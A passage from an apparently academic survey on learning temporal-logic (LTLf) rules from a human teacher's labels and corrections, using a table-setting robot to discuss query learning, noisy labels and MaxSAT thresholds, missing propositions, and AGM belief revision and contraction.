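Setting the limit just above the target's size also gives the learner information it would not have in practice. If the limit is too low, the learner may report that no formula fits, or it may return a smaller formula that happens to fit. With a limit of five, for example, it could return F(plate ∧ F bowl), the last formula in the earlier worked sequence.

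Roy and Huang subtract the ten initial runs from the average of 12.5 labels in the environments and report 2.5 further questions. But some sessions used only five labels in total, so the initial sample probably contained repeated runs that they counted once. In that case, the learner asked more than 2.5 further questions on average. The targets in the environments were also smaller than those for free traces. For targets of size five, the averages were 14.0 labels in the environments and 15.7 for free traces.

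Human mistakes would matter much more than these differences, because one wrong label is enough to delete the teacher's rule. If a teacher mislabels 6% of executions, only about 37% of sessions with 16 labels will contain no mistakes.

### Differences that the environment hides

If a robot can place each object only once, F(plate ∧ F bowl) and the teacher's rule agree on every run the robot can produce. Roy and Huang call such formulas equivalent relative to an environment. When their learner is given the environment, it searches only feasible runs for a disagreement, so it treats these two formulas as one candidate. The N − 1 bound still holds, but N may be smaller.

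In the taxi environment, "eventually deliver the passenger" and "eventually pick up the passenger and later deliver them" are equivalent in this sense, because the taxi cannot deliver someone who is not on board. The learner returned the target formula itself in 30 of 80 environment sessions, compared with 85 of 100 sessions with free traces. In the others, it returned a formula that agreed with the target on every relevant run.

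This saves labels and avoids asking the teacher about impossible runs, but the result depends on what the robot can do. If the robot later learns to lift the bowl and put it back, F(plate ∧ F bowl) will allow it to put the bowl down too early and repeat the step after placing the plate. The learner will then have to compare formulas that it had previously treated as equivalent.

### Testing the final formula

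Roy and Huang's quicker version compares the hypothesis with only three rivals at a time and stops if none of them leads to a question. Depending on how it chose the rivals, it needed up to 2.5 fewer labels on average for free traces and up to 3.8 fewer in the environments. But it often stopped with the wrong formula, in many cases because all three rivals were just rewritten versions of the hypothesis.

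A final test can catch some of these errors. The learner fixes its formula, draws P new runs at random and asks the teacher to label them. Angluin had proposed random tests of this kind as a substitute for equivalence queries. If the formula is wrong on more than a fraction ε of such runs, the probability that it passes all P tests is at most

(1 − ε)ᴾ ≤ e^(−εP).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives ε = ln(1/δ)/P. With P = 60 tests and δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.05, so a formula that misjudges more than 5% of runs has at most a 5% chance of passing. The tests require nearly four times as many labels as learning the formula did.

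Roy and Huang applied the test to the wrong formulas that the quicker version had returned:

| Setting | Wrong formulas | Exposed by 60 tests | Exposed by 300 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| free traces | 44 | 44 | – |
| environments | 135 | 3 | 21 |

The 300 tests exposed all 15 wrong formulas in the locked-door layouts, but only 6 of 105 in the office and none of 15 in the taxi environment. The undetected formulas were wrong on at most about 0.2% of random runs. A formula with a 0.2% error rate has an 89% chance of passing 60 tests, and a 95% chance of detecting it would require about 1,500 tests.

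These results are consistent with the bound, which limits only how often the formula is wrong on runs drawn in the same way as the tests. The test runs in the environments came from random actions, but a robot following a formula does not act at random. If its formula is F bowl, it will go straight for the bowl and ignore the plate. The robot could produce that run at every meal even if random actions hardly ever produce it.

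The learner could instead test runs from the robot's normal use. If the teacher accepts 60 table settings in a row, the same calculation gives an upper limit on how often the robot will set the table unacceptably. This assumes that the settings are independent draws from the robot's normal behaviour and that the teacher judges them correctly. But this test cannot reveal a needless ban on forks, because none of the 60 runs would contain a fork.

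### What finitely many runs can establish

Without a limit on formula size, no finite set of labelled runs could identify the teacher's rule. Suppose the longest labelled run has 100 steps. The formula "the teacher's rule holds, or the run has more than 100 steps" fits every label but accepts every longer run. LTLf can express this exception by nesting the operator X 100 times. Labelling a longer run that breaks the teacher's rule would rule out this formula, but not one with a later exception. Later exceptions need more nested X operators, so a size limit excludes such formulas once the exception is late enough.

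In *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples*, ten Cate, Fisman and colleagues (2026) studied whether restricting the operators can also solve the problem. A finite set of labelled runs characterises a formula within a class if every formula in that class that fits the labels is equivalent to it. They proved that, for finite runs and at least two propositions, every formula in a class has such a set only if the permitted operators all come from one of six lists. In the table below, F⁺ means "at some step after the current one".

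| Permitted operators | Example |
|---|---|
| F⁺, X, ∧, *true* | plate ∧ F⁺ bowl |
| F, ∨, *true*, *false* | F(plate ∨ bowl) |
| F, ¬, *true*, *false* | ¬F fork |
| F, F⁺, X, *true* | X F bowl |
| X, ¬ | X ¬plate |
| F⁺, ¬ | ¬F⁺ fork |

None of the lists contains "until", and none contains both "and" and "or". But the operators in the top row can express something close to the teacher's rule. The formula F⁺(plate ∧ F⁺ bowl) agrees with the rule if, in every run, the robot places nothing in the first step and places each object at most once.

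Fortin, Konev and colleagues (2022), in *Unique Characterisability and Learnability of Temporal Instance Queries*, had already proved the result for the operators in that row. They also showed that for some classes of rules that each describe a single sequence of events, the example set grows only polynomially with the size of the rule. A learner can identify these rules efficiently with membership queries. With more general combinations of F⁺ and "and", the example sets can grow faster than any polynomial.

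These results require examples that work for every learner that fits the labels. A finite set of examples is always enough for a learner that tries formulas in a fixed order and returns the first one that fits. Only finitely many formulas come before the teacher's, and once the labels have refuted those that aren't equivalent to it, the learner will return the teacher's formula or an equivalent one. Ten Cate and colleagues use this idea, which goes back to Gold, to show that every LTL formula has a suitable finite set for some learner.

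Teachers can also label patterns instead of single runs. If the robot places at most one object at each step, three labelled patterns determine the teacher's rule completely:

| Pattern | Label |
|---|---|
| any steps without a bowl, a plate, any steps, a bowl, any steps | accepted |
| any steps without a bowl | rejected |
| any steps without a plate, a bowl, any steps | rejected |

Every possible run fits exactly one of these patterns, which ten Cate and colleagues call schematic examples. They prove that finitely many schematic examples are enough to identify any formula built from F⁺, "and" and "or". They suspect, but have not proved, that this is not true of full LTL. A spoken correction such as "never put the bowl down before a plate" labels a whole pattern, which helps explain why it can be more useful than many verdicts on individual runs.

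### Runs that the robot never tries

Roy and Huang's learner can ask about runs that its hypothesis forbids. A robot that learns only from ordinary corrections never performs such runs, so the teacher never judges them. Wang and Fitzgerald point out that a correction shows how a person would change the robot's behaviour from a particular state, but not how they would judge every possible behaviour.

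Learning theorists call this kind of feedback apple tasting, because you find out whether an apple is good only if you eat it. Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, study a learner that chooses which apple to consider next. Eating a bad apple and leaving a good one both count as mistakes, but the learner never finds out about the good apples it left. When the labels are correct, the smallest number of mistakes a learner can guarantee over n apples either stays constant, grows no faster than log n, grows roughly as √n, or grows in proportion to n, depending on the class of candidate rules.

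The √n pattern reflects a trade-off that a robot also faces. Suppose ten optional objects, such as a fork and a napkin, would each be useful at ten of the next 100 meals. Trying each object once could lead to ten rejected runs. But if the robot never tries an object that the teacher would have accepted, it misses ten chances to use it. With √n objects that are each useful √n times, either choice can lead to about √n mistakes.

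A class of formulas with a size limit is finite, so it falls under the constant pattern, but the constant may be large. The robot also has to try some runs that it expects the teacher to reject, because if it always followed the most cautious formula, it would avoid visible mistakes but keep missing opportunities.

Learning to avoid corrections can stop a robot from doing its task. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) describes a simulated lunar lander whose supervisor intervened only when it descended too fast near the ground. A learner that only tried to avoid interventions learned to stay away from the ground. A learner using the paper's method, which also keeps the new behaviour close to an earlier policy, such as one learned from demonstrations, landed successfully.

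A teacher who objects only to a bowl without a plate would never correct a robot that leaves the table empty. The demonstration "plate, then bowl" does not rule out a formula that allows an empty table, or one that forbids forks. To learn whether forks are allowed, the robot has to lay one or ask about a run that includes one. Laying a fork is harmless, but a robot should not test a ban on carrying knives past a child by breaking it. It could instead show the teacher a simulation of the run or describe it, although the teacher's verdict would then depend on how accurate the simulation or description was.

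## What can a learner do when a correction contradicts earlier evidence?

A teacher who accepted the run "fork, plate, bowl" on Monday may reject it on Friday. No formula can be both true and false of the same run, so a learner that requires a consistent formula has nothing to return. A conflict occurs when no formula in the learner's class fits all the evidence. *Conflict-Aware Active Automata Learning* (Ferreira, Henry and colleagues, 2023) uses nearly the same definition for programs that learn a model of a system by testing it.

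Conflicts have several causes, and each calls for a different response:

| Cause | Earlier evidence | New evidence | What the learner has |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong label | "fork, plate, bowl" accepted | the teacher, distracted, rejects the same run | one trace with both labels |
| change of mind | "fork, plate, bowl" accepted | the teacher no longer wants forks and rejects the same run | one trace with both labels |
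| missing proposition | "plate, bowl" accepted | the robot uses a dirty plate, and the teacher rejects the run | one trace with both labels |
| class too small | "plate, bowl" and "tray, bowl" accepted | the teacher rejects "bowl" | three different traces that no formula in the class fits |
| stated requirement | "fork, plate, bowl" accepted | the teacher says "never use forks" | a requirement that is false on an accepted trace |

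A person may contradict an earlier label by mistake, because they changed their mind, or because of a detail the trace does not record, such as a dirty plate. All three give the learner the same data, so it cannot tell them apart from the labels alone. A Bayesian learner may not detect the contradiction, because opposite labels on the same trace largely cancel out.

In the tray example, the class is Shah and colleagues' template, which has no "or". All three labels are correct, but the learner would also find a formula if it discarded any one of them and fit the other two.

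### Fitting the error

A wrong label often causes no conflict. As long as no run has both labels, a formula that lists the differences between accepted and rejected runs fits them all. *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data* (Gaglione, Neider and colleagues, 2021) gives the size of this formula as on the order of the square of the number of runs, multiplied by the length of the longest run. A learner that raises its size limit whenever it finds no formula will therefore eventually find one that fits every label, including the wrong ones.

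Suppose the teacher has accepted "plate, bowl" and "fork, plate, bowl", has rejected "plate" and "bowl", and now rejects "plate, fork, bowl" by mistake. The formula F(plate ∧ X bowl), which requires the bowl to come immediately after the plate, fits all five labels. It is also one symbol shorter than the teacher's rule, so the learner has no reason to suspect a mistake.

If the teacher then accepts "plate, nothing, bowl", that formula fails. The learner needs something like F(plate ∧ X(¬fork U bowl)), which allows a pause between the plate and the bowl but not a fork. The new label was correct, but it made the learner describe the earlier mistake more precisely.

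Gaglione and colleagues measured how wrong labels affect an exact search. They generated 148 sets of 12 to 1,000 labelled runs from common LTL patterns, then made a second version of each set with up to 5% of the labels reversed. Neider and Gavran's SAT-based learner, given 15 minutes per set, timed out on 36 of the original sets and 124 of the noisy ones.

### Tolerating some errors

The alternative is to accept a formula that gets a few labels wrong. Gaglione and colleagues define the loss of a formula as the share of labelled runs that it misclassifies:

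loss = misclassified runs / all labelled runs.

The user chooses a threshold κ, and the learner looks for a smallest formula whose loss is at most κ. With κ = 0, this is the same as the exact search.

The learner searches for a formula with a MaxSAT solver, which must satisfy every hard clause and maximizes the total weight of the soft clauses it satisfies. The hard clauses ensure that the solution is a well-formed LTL formula and that its value on each run is computed correctly. Each soft clause is satisfied when the formula's value on a run matches the teacher's label. If each of N runs has weight 1/N, the total weight of the satisfied soft clauses equals one minus the loss. The learner starts with formulas of size one and increases the size until that total reaches 1 − κ.

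The search no longer has to stop when the same trace has two opposite labels, because the solver can violate one of the two soft clauses. Gaglione and colleagues assume this case doesn't occur, but their encoding could handle it.

The 2021 experiments gave these results:

| Learner | Timeouts, original labels | Timeouts, noisy labels | Mean size, original | Mean size, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
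| exact | 36 | 124 | 3.76 | 5.96 |
| κ = 0.001 | 47 | 130 | 3.47 | 4.89 |
| κ = 0.05 | 27 | 87 | 2.86 | 2.95 |
| κ = 0.10 | 26 | 40 | 2.59 | 2.54 |

With κ = 0.10, noise made little difference to the size of the formulas and added only 14 timeouts. But the researchers measured time and size, not whether the formulas were right. Only three of the twelve patterns behind the data have size three or less, so formulas with a mean size of about 2.5 must often leave out part of the pattern. The κ = 0.05 learner timed out on 87 noisy sets, even though its threshold was already high enough to admit the true formula despite the noise. So the κ = 0.10 learner is probably faster because it stops at a formula shorter than the true one.

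An error threshold can also hide the fact that the class of formulas is too small. *Learning Temporal Logic Properties* (Gaglione, Roy and colleagues, 2022) describes 300 runs of a pushing robot, half of which followed one strategy. In 37 seconds, the program found an STL formula of size two that misclassified 58 runs. A formula of size three misclassified 47 and took 38 minutes. It is unlikely that 47 labels were wrong, and more likely that no formula that short describes the strategy. The loss counts a misclassified run the same way whether the label is wrong or the formula is inadequate.

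Five of the twelve entries in Neider and Roy's comparison of LTL learners can handle noisy labels, and of those five, only the MaxSAT method guarantees a smallest formula. Neider and Roy add that most learners built on constraint solvers could be extended to handle noise in the same way.

### How a threshold can lose a correction

Suppose the learner holds the teacher's rule, F bowl ∧ (¬bowl U plate), which fits 19 labelled runs, 14 accepted and 5 rejected. A small child now joins the family for dinner. The robot lays a knife within the child's reach, and the teacher rejects the run "knife, plate, bowl". The learner compares the old rule with a version that adds G ¬knife.

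The old rule misclassifies one run in 20, so its loss is 0.05. If κ is 0.10, that loss is acceptable, and the learner keeps the old rule because it is shorter, so the robot will lay the knife again.

Lowering κ does not solve the problem, because the loss does not account for how serious each error is. With 20 runs, a threshold below 0.05 tolerates no errors, and a threshold of 0.05 or more tolerates any single error, including the most serious one.

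The learner could instead give the correction more weight, or make its clause hard:

| Treatment of the correction | Loss of the old rule | Result at κ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| same weight as any other run | 1/20 = 0.05 | old rule stays |
| double weight | 2/21 ≈ 0.095 | old rule stays |
| triple weight | 3/22 ≈ 0.136 | learner bans knives |
| accepted and rejected runs each get half the total weight | 0.5/6 ≈ 0.083 | old rule stays |
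| hard clause | not allowed | learner bans knives |

In general, a correction with weight w overrules N older runs of weight one only if w/(N + w) is greater than κ, so w must exceed κN/(1 − κ). With κ = 0.10, this threshold is about 2.1 for 19 runs and about 22 for 200. A fixed weight of three is no longer enough once the learner has 27 older runs, so a robot that has worked well for a family for a month is harder to correct than a new one.

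Gaglione and colleagues proposed giving each class half the total weight for a different reason. If a set contains one accepted run and 99 rejected ones, the formula *false* misclassifies only 1% of them. Robots that learn from demonstrations have the opposite imbalance. After 19 accepted runs and one rejection, *true* has a loss of only 0.05, so the threshold readmits this trivial formula even though the rejection had refuted it. Balancing the classes prevents this by giving the single rejection half the total weight. But each further rejection reduces the weight of the others, and in the knife example balancing would have worked only if the teacher had previously rejected at most three runs.

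Repeating the correction may not help either. Gaglione and colleagues treat the labelled runs as a set, so three identical rejections count as one unless the program is written to give repeated runs more weight.

With more candidate formulas, a correction can not only be lost but also lead the learner to adopt a rule the teacher didn't intend. Suppose two of the accepted runs began with a fork and the other twelve with the plate. The formula plate ∧ F bowl, which requires the robot to start with the plate, misclassifies those two runs. Before the correction, its loss was 2/19, just over the threshold. The formula correctly rejects "knife, plate, bowl", so after the correction its loss is 2/20, exactly 0.10. It is shorter than the teacher's rule, so the learner adopts it. The robot is then no longer allowed to start with a fork, but it is still allowed to lay a knife after the plate.

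### When the correction is the mistake

Making the clause hard guarantees that the learner obeys the correction, even if the teacher gave it by mistake. Suppose two of the 14 accepted runs had included a knife and the new rejection was a mistake. The hard clause rules out the old rule, and the knife ban misclassifies the two accepted runs. The threshold allows this loss of 0.10, so the learner overrules two correct labels to satisfy a wrong one. If the teacher makes two hard corrections that contradict each other, no formula satisfies both, and the learner again has a contradiction to resolve.

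How often this would happen depends on the robot's failure rate. In the earlier example of a robot that fails in 5% of its runs, only 45% of the teacher's stops marked a real failure, so a learner that turned every stop into a hard clause would be wrong more than half the time.

It may still be sensible for a safety correction. Let p be the probability that the correction is right. Obeying it is the better choice if

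p × (cost of ignoring a correct one) > (1 − p) × (cost of obeying a mistaken one).

With p = 0.45, the first cost has to be only about 1.2 times the second for obeying to be the better choice. A child's injury is far worse than a dinner without knives, so the learner should obey even a doubtful correction about knives. The two costs are similar for forks, so the learner can reasonably wait for more evidence before obeying a doubtful correction about them.

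Better still, the learner can ask the teacher. The MaxSAT solution identifies the runs that the formula misclassifies, so the learner could show them to the teacher before discarding them. In the knife example, it need only ask, "You rejected this run. Should I never lay a knife?"

### Errors in the record of a run

A teacher's label can be correct even when the trace was recorded incorrectly. For example, a robot might place the plate and then the bowl, but record "nothing, bowl" because its camera missed the plate. The teacher accepts what they saw, so the learner receives an accepted trace that violates the teacher's rule.

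Fahim and colleagues address this problem in a paper from July 2026. For each recorded trace, their learner considers every trace of the same length that differs in at most k proposition values. At least one trace in this group has to agree with the label. With the propositions *plate*, *bowl* and *fork* and k = 1, the group for "nothing, bowl" contains seven traces: the record itself and six versions with one value changed. One of the six is "plate, bowl", so the learner can still accept the teacher's rule. The learner may also leave a share κ of the groups without a trace that agrees with the label.

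This leniency also weakens corrections. When the teacher rejects "bowl", the group for that run includes a version in which the robot placed nothing. F bowl is false on that version, so the formula now counts as consistent with the rejection that used to refute it.

The results so far are modest. In one test, the true rule was that whenever a room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning must be on at the next step (G((hot ∧ occupied) → X AC)). The researchers altered the recorded traces in four ways and set κ to 0.25. An ordinary MaxSAT learner returned formulas such as X hot. The researchers' learner returned G(AC → occupied) in three of the four cases, after 7 to 27 seconds. That formula at least connects the right facts, but a controller could satisfy it by never switching the air conditioning on.

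In six further tests on common patterns, with κ between 0.14 and 0.25, no learned formula matched the target exactly. Fahim and colleagues also gave the MaxSAT learner a hint about which propositions the formula must contain. With this hint, it returned the same formula as the new method in four of the ten tests, usually much faster, so some of the improvement probably comes from the hint. They call their results preliminary.

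### When the vocabulary is too small

Suppose the robot lays a dirty plate and then a bowl, and the teacher rejects the run. Its trace is "plate, bowl", the same as the demonstration's. A larger formula class cannot help, because any formula has the same truth value on identical traces. Tolerating one error lets the learner continue, but it will either keep using dirty plates or stop using plates altogether. The learner needs a new proposition, *clean*, to tell the two runs apart.

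Adding it raises a practical problem because the old traces don't record whether the plates were clean. If the robot has kept its camera footage, it can check. If not, it can treat the missing values as unknown and require only that some way of filling them in agrees with each label, an option suggested by the groups that Fahim and colleagues use.

*Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues, 2022) studies a related case, in which the learner has the right propositions but unreliable sensors. The agent earns a reward for taking coffee to an office without hitting an obstacle, and must infer the reward machine behind these rewards. In one example, the sensor reports an obstacle in a cell that is free. A successful trip through that cell then produces the same record as a failed trip through a real obstacle nearby. No reward machine can give both trips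 the right reward, and a program that keeps looking for one may build larger and larger machines.

Not every misreading does this. If either coffee or water would earn the reward, a sensor that mistakes water for coffee causes no conflict.

Their algorithm keeps a probability for each proposition in each place and updates it as new readings arrive. When these probabilities have changed enough, it discards the current machine and all the stored counterexamples, and starts collecting evidence again. The researchers tested it in simulation on 75 house plans. It inferred a machine on every plan with the updates, but without them the inference took unreasonably long on 12 plans, which the researchers removed. They also capped the machine at four states, so that a search that could not succeed would end.

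A robot with 20 labels from a teacher should keep the labels and rebuild only the traces. The teacher's judgment of Monday's dinner is still valid even if the robot has revised its estimate of what was on the table.

### Discounting corrections that no hypothesis explains

A robot with a missing proposition could at least avoid learning something false. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) developed a way to do this for robots that learn numerical costs. Suppose a robot arm carries a cup and represents the cup's height above the table but not its tilt. A person twists the cup upright, which also changes its height a little. If the robot assumes that every correction concerns a feature it represents, it will infer that the person wants a different height.

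One robot compares the person's push with the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the features in its model. If the person pushed much harder than necessary, they were probably trying to change something else. The robot then scales down its update according to the probability that its features explain the correction, and makes no update if that probability is zero.

Twelve people tested the method by correcting a robot arm as it carried a cup. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, it ended up significantly closer to the intended behaviour than a robot that always learned from corrections. When it had the feature, the two did about equally well. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method.

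The method fails when a known feature happens to explain the correction. In another test, people moved the arm to keep a cup away from their bodies, but the robot had no feature for distance from the body. Some of these movements also stayed away from a laptop, and from one of them the robot inferred with high confidence that distance from the laptop mattered. Bobu and colleagues expect such confusions to be more common with richer hypothesis classes, where some hypothesis can explain almost any single input. Enlarging a formula class has the same drawback, because it removes conflicts that would have revealed a missing proposition.

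Discounting a safety correction is risky in the same way as using an error threshold. If the robot has no proposition for *knife*, it can't explain the teacher's objection, and it will lay the knife again if it ignores corrections it can't explain. Low confidence should therefore make the robot stop and ask. Bobu and colleagues themselves suggest switching to a more expressive hypothesis class when no hypothesis explains the input well.

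### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | Suits | Goes wrong when |
|---|---|---|
| let the majority of labels decide | occasional slips | the minority label is a rare but important correction |
| trust the latest label | a teacher who has changed their mind | the latest label is a slip |
| ask again | any cause, if the teacher can explain | the teacher repeats a misunderstanding or loses patience |
| enlarge the class | rules that need "or" or a longer formula | the label is wrong, and the larger class fits the error |
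| add a proposition | different runs with identical traces | the robot cannot sense the new fact reliably |

Ferreira and colleagues built a framework that can settle conflicting observations by majority or by trusting the latest one. It stores all observations outside the learner. When a new observation conflicts with an old one, the framework revises the store and restarts the learner from it, so tests whose results are still valid need not be repeated. The usual approach instead repeats each test several times and gives the learner the majority result as final. In their experiments, the new framework kept the latest observation and, at the end, chose the model that had appeared most often during learning. On 36 models of real systems with simulated noise, it found the correct model in 95.5% of runs, compared with 79.5% for the usual approach. Ferreira and colleagues did not test systems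 that change during learning, where trusting the latest observation makes most sense.

Both approaches repeated each test at least five times, which few people would put up with. A robot could ask for two verdicts on each run and a third only if they differ. If the teacher is wrong 6% of the time, a session with 16 runs would then need about 34 verdicts, and the chance that every final label is correct would rise from 37% with one verdict per run to 85%. This assumes that the mistakes are independent, but a teacher who has misunderstood the question will give the same wrong answer twice.

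A learner can ask fewer questions by asking only when a conflict arises, and it learns more from a reason than from another verdict. The robot could show the teacher recordings of Monday's and Friday's dinners and ask why only the first was acceptable. The teacher might say they pressed the wrong button, in which case the learner should drop a label, or that a plate was dirty, which gives the learner the proposition it was missing.

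The correction "We don't use forks any more" is harder to act on. Trusting the latest label relabels only one run, "fork, plate, bowl". The learner may still have ten other accepted runs with forks, which contradict the teacher's new rule. If it keeps them, it will conclude that forks are allowed except in that one sequence.

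## Which earlier requirements should be given up?

A learner cannot obey "We don't use forks any more" while it still counts ten earlier runs with forks as acceptable, so it has to give something up. Belief revision is the study of how to choose what to give up. Its standard theory, AGM, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. For this learner, a belief is a requirement that it thinks every acceptable run must meet. The learner also believes everything that follows from its beliefs.

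*From Doyle to AGM* (2026) distinguishes three operations. Expansion adds a belief without checking whether it fits the others. Contraction removes a belief. Revision adds a belief and keeps the whole set consistent. The Levi identity builds revision out of the other two: first remove whatever contradicts the new information, then add it. If K is the set of beliefs and μ the new one, then

revision of K by μ = (K contracted by ¬μ) expanded by μ.

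AGM does not prescribe one way to contract. It sets conditions, called postulates, that any reasonable method should meet. Klumpp and Ribeiro (2024), in *Effective AGM Belief Contraction*, list eight, of which these are the basic six:

| Postulate | What it demands when the learner gives up a requirement |
|---|---|
| closure | the learner still holds everything that follows from what it kept |
| inclusion | the learner gains no new requirements |
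| vacuity | if the learner never held the requirement, nothing changes |
| success | the requirement is gone, unless no possible run could break it |
| recovery | adding the requirement back would restore all the old beliefs |
| extensionality | equivalent wordings of the requirement give the same result |

The other two postulates apply when the learner gives up a conjunction. The main postulates for revision are that the learner accepts the new belief, that it gives up nothing if the new belief is consistent with what it already believes, and that the result is consistent if the new belief is. AGM revision therefore always accepts the latest information, whereas an error-tolerant learner can reject it when other evidence outweighs it.

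### What must go when the teacher accepts "bowl only"

Suppose the learner holds three requirements: no fork (G ¬fork), bowl eventually (F bowl) and plate first (¬bowl U plate). The teacher then accepts "bowl only". This run contains a bowl and no fork, so the learner may keep the first two requirements. But it breaks "plate first", so the learner must change or drop that requirement.

When the teacher shows that a requirement does not hold and does not state a new one, the revision is a contraction. A rejected run usually needs only an expansion, in which the learner adds a requirement that excludes the run. The learner can keep all the old requirements unless the rejected run was the only one they allowed.

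Even here, the six postulates allow any of the four new rules in the table below as the result of giving up "plate first", and all four accept "bowl only". The last column shows how many runs each rule permits out of the 64 in which the robot places a plate, a bowl, a fork or nothing at each of three steps. Shorter runs count as if the robot did nothing for the remaining steps.

| Rule | nothing, bowl | bowl, plate | fork, bowl | Permitted runs |
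|---|---|---|---|---|
| the old rule, for comparison | no | no | no | 6 |
| the old rule, plus the single run "bowl only" | no | no | no | 7 |
| plate first, but only if there is a plate | yes | no | no | 13 |
| no requirement about plates | yes | yes | no | 19 |
| forks forbidden only when the plate comes first | yes | yes | yes | 34 |

The single exception changes behaviour least. It is also the only possible result if the learner treats the verdict as information about that run alone, because only one run can refute the belief that "bowl only" is unacceptable. But it is a poor generalisation because it lets the robot put down a lone bowl only at the first step. The learner has to go beyond what the teacher said to conclude that the verdict refutes the whole requirement.

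In the bottom row, the learner has partly given up its ban on forks, although the verdict did not concern forks. Recovery allows this because adding "plate first" back would restore the ban. Without recovery, the other five postulates would even allow the learner to discard every requirement and adopt *true*.

Recovery can bring back requirements that the teacher did not ask to restore. Suppose the learner gives up the belief that there must be a plate. It must then also give up "plate first", which requires a plate. If the teacher later says "there should be a plate after all", recovery also restores the old order, although the teacher said nothing about order. *Compositional Belief Update* (Delgrande, Jin and Pelletier, 2014) singles out recovery among the postulates that other researchers have disputed.

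### When several requirements could be to blame

A statement can also contradict several requirements jointly without contradicting any one of them. Suppose the teacher says "Put out only one thing", and the robot places one object at a time. "Bowl eventually" and "plate first" together need two objects, but each could be met with one. The learner can drop either requirement and keep the other, or it can treat the two options as equally good and accept either object alone.

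All three results are consistent and contain the new requirement. Delgrande and colleagues note that AGM does not determine which beliefs to drop. The learner needs some ranking of its requirements, or of the runs it might have to allow, and that ranking has to come from a source other than logic.

The learner could rank requirements by the evidence behind them. If the teacher once said "always put out a bowl", and the learner inferred "plate first" from two identical demonstrations, it should give up "plate first" before the bowl requirement. It should rank a ban on forks even lower if it inferred the ban only because no demonstration included a fork.

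### Was the learner wrong, or has the wish changed?

AGM revision suits a learner that gets better information about a fixed world. Katsuno and Mendelzon proposed a separate operation, update, for a world that changes. Here the relevant part of the world is what the teacher wants. The learner should revise if the teacher never cared about the plate and it read too much into the demonstrations, but update if the teacher used to care and has stopped.

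The two operations can produce different results from the same sentence. Suppose the learner knows that the teacher wants either a fork or a spoon but not both, and then hears that the teacher wants a fork. With revision, the learner combines the two facts and concludes that the teacher doesn't want a spoon. With update, the learner considers each possibility separately and changes it as little as possible to fit the new sentence. If the teacher wanted a fork, nothing changes, but if the teacher wanted a spoon, the teacher now wants both. The learner is then sure about the fork but unsure about the spoon.

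The distinction between revision and update determines how a learner should treat its stored labels. Under revision, the teacher's wish has not changed, so the new formula should fit every label, old and new. If the teacher rejected "bowl only" earlier and accepts it now, one of those labels must be a mistake. Under update, both can be correct, because the teacher's wish may have changed between them.

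The learner does not have to discard all its old labels after an update. If the teacher only drops a requirement, every run that was acceptable still is, so only the old rejections are in doubt. If the teacher only adds one, rejected runs stay rejected and only the old acceptances are in doubt. After "We don't use forks any more", the learner can discard the ten accepted runs with forks and keep the rest of its evidence.

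Dropping the plate requirement is harder. An old rejection of "plate" still makes sense, because that run has no bowl. An old rejection of "bowl, plate" still makes sense if a plate is now optional but has to come first, but not if the teacher no longer cares about plates at all. The learner would have to ask which is true, and it should also ask whether it had been wrong before or the teacher now wants something different.

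The postulates for update are no more settled than those for revision. Delgrande and colleagues' own update operator does not satisfy all eight, and they report that Herzig and Rifi consider three of them undesirable and a fourth unimportant.

### Computing a contraction in LTL

A program needs a method that works for any requirement it may have to give up. Klumpp and Ribeiro proved that in LTL and many similar logics, some contraction functions satisfy all eight postulates but cannot be computed by any program. Such functions exist for every set of beliefs with infinitely many consequences that differ in meaning. Even G ¬fork alone has infinitely many, since it implies no fork at step one, none at step two, and so on.

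Klumpp and Ribeiro prove this by counting. They build a different contraction function from each ordering of an infinite list of formulas. There are uncountably many orderings but only countably many programs, so no program computes most of these functions. Restricting what the learner can express does not help unless only finitely many distinct beliefs remain. They think revision probably has the same problem, because the Levi identity defines it through contraction.

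This matters less for a dinner table. If the number of steps has a fixed limit, there are only finitely many possible runs, and so only finitely many rules that differ in what they permit. Every contraction is then computable. The theorem also does not rule out computable methods for infinite runs, and Klumpp and Ribeiro describe a large family of them based on Büchi automata. A Büchi automaton reads an infinite run and accepts it if it can keep returning to a marked state.

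In this method, one automaton accepts the runs that satisfy the learner's current requirements. To give up a requirement, the learner chooses a second automaton that accepts only runs breaking that requirement, and merges the two. This operation, called contraction, is computable exactly when the choice of the second automaton is computable. The merged automaton may accept a set of runs that no single LTL formula describes, so a teacher might not be able to read the result as a formula.

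The choice can come from a preference between runs, which a further automaton represents by reading two runs side by side and accepting if the second is more plausible. The learner then admits the most plausible runs that break the unwanted requirement. To guarantee all eight postulates, the preference has to meet two conditions:

- Maximal cut: whenever some run breaks a requirement, there is a most plausible run that does.
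- Mirroring: if neither of two runs is more plausible than the other, any run that beats one also beats the other.

Gaißer, Klumpp and Ribeiro (2026), in *Constructive Preference Relations*, proved that a program can check mirroring but that no program can check maximal cut in every case. They encoded a simple computer with fixed memory as a preference in which each state of the computer is less plausible than the next. If the computer can run forever, it must eventually return to an earlier state, and no state in the resulting loop is the most plausible. Checking maximal cut would therefore require deciding whether such a computer can ever run forever, which is known to be impossible in general.

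They therefore offer preferences that meet both conditions by design. A designer can sort runs into a finite list of ranks, prefer runs in which something happens sooner, or prefer runs close to those the learner already accepts. The designer can also stack these preferences, so that one breaks ties left by another.

Ranks work well for the table-setting example. If runs with a bowl and no fork rank above all others, giving up "plate first" leaves the other two requirements intact. If runs with a bowl and neither plate nor fork rank higher still, the result is "plate first, but only if there is a plate".

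Closeness works badly on its own. The standard measure of distance between two runs is the largest number of propositions on which they differ at any single step. Take any run in which the robot places one object at a time and eventually stops. Replacing each placement with "nothing" and adding a plate and then a bowl at the end gives a run that the learner accepts and that differs from the original by at most one proposition at each step. All runs of this kind that break "plate first" are therefore equally close to the accepted runs, including an empty table and "fork, bowl". A learner that admitted them all would no longer require a bowl or forbid forks in general. Placing the ranks above closeness prevents this, but the designer must then decide beforehand which requirements matter most.

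### Keeping as much of the old formula as possible

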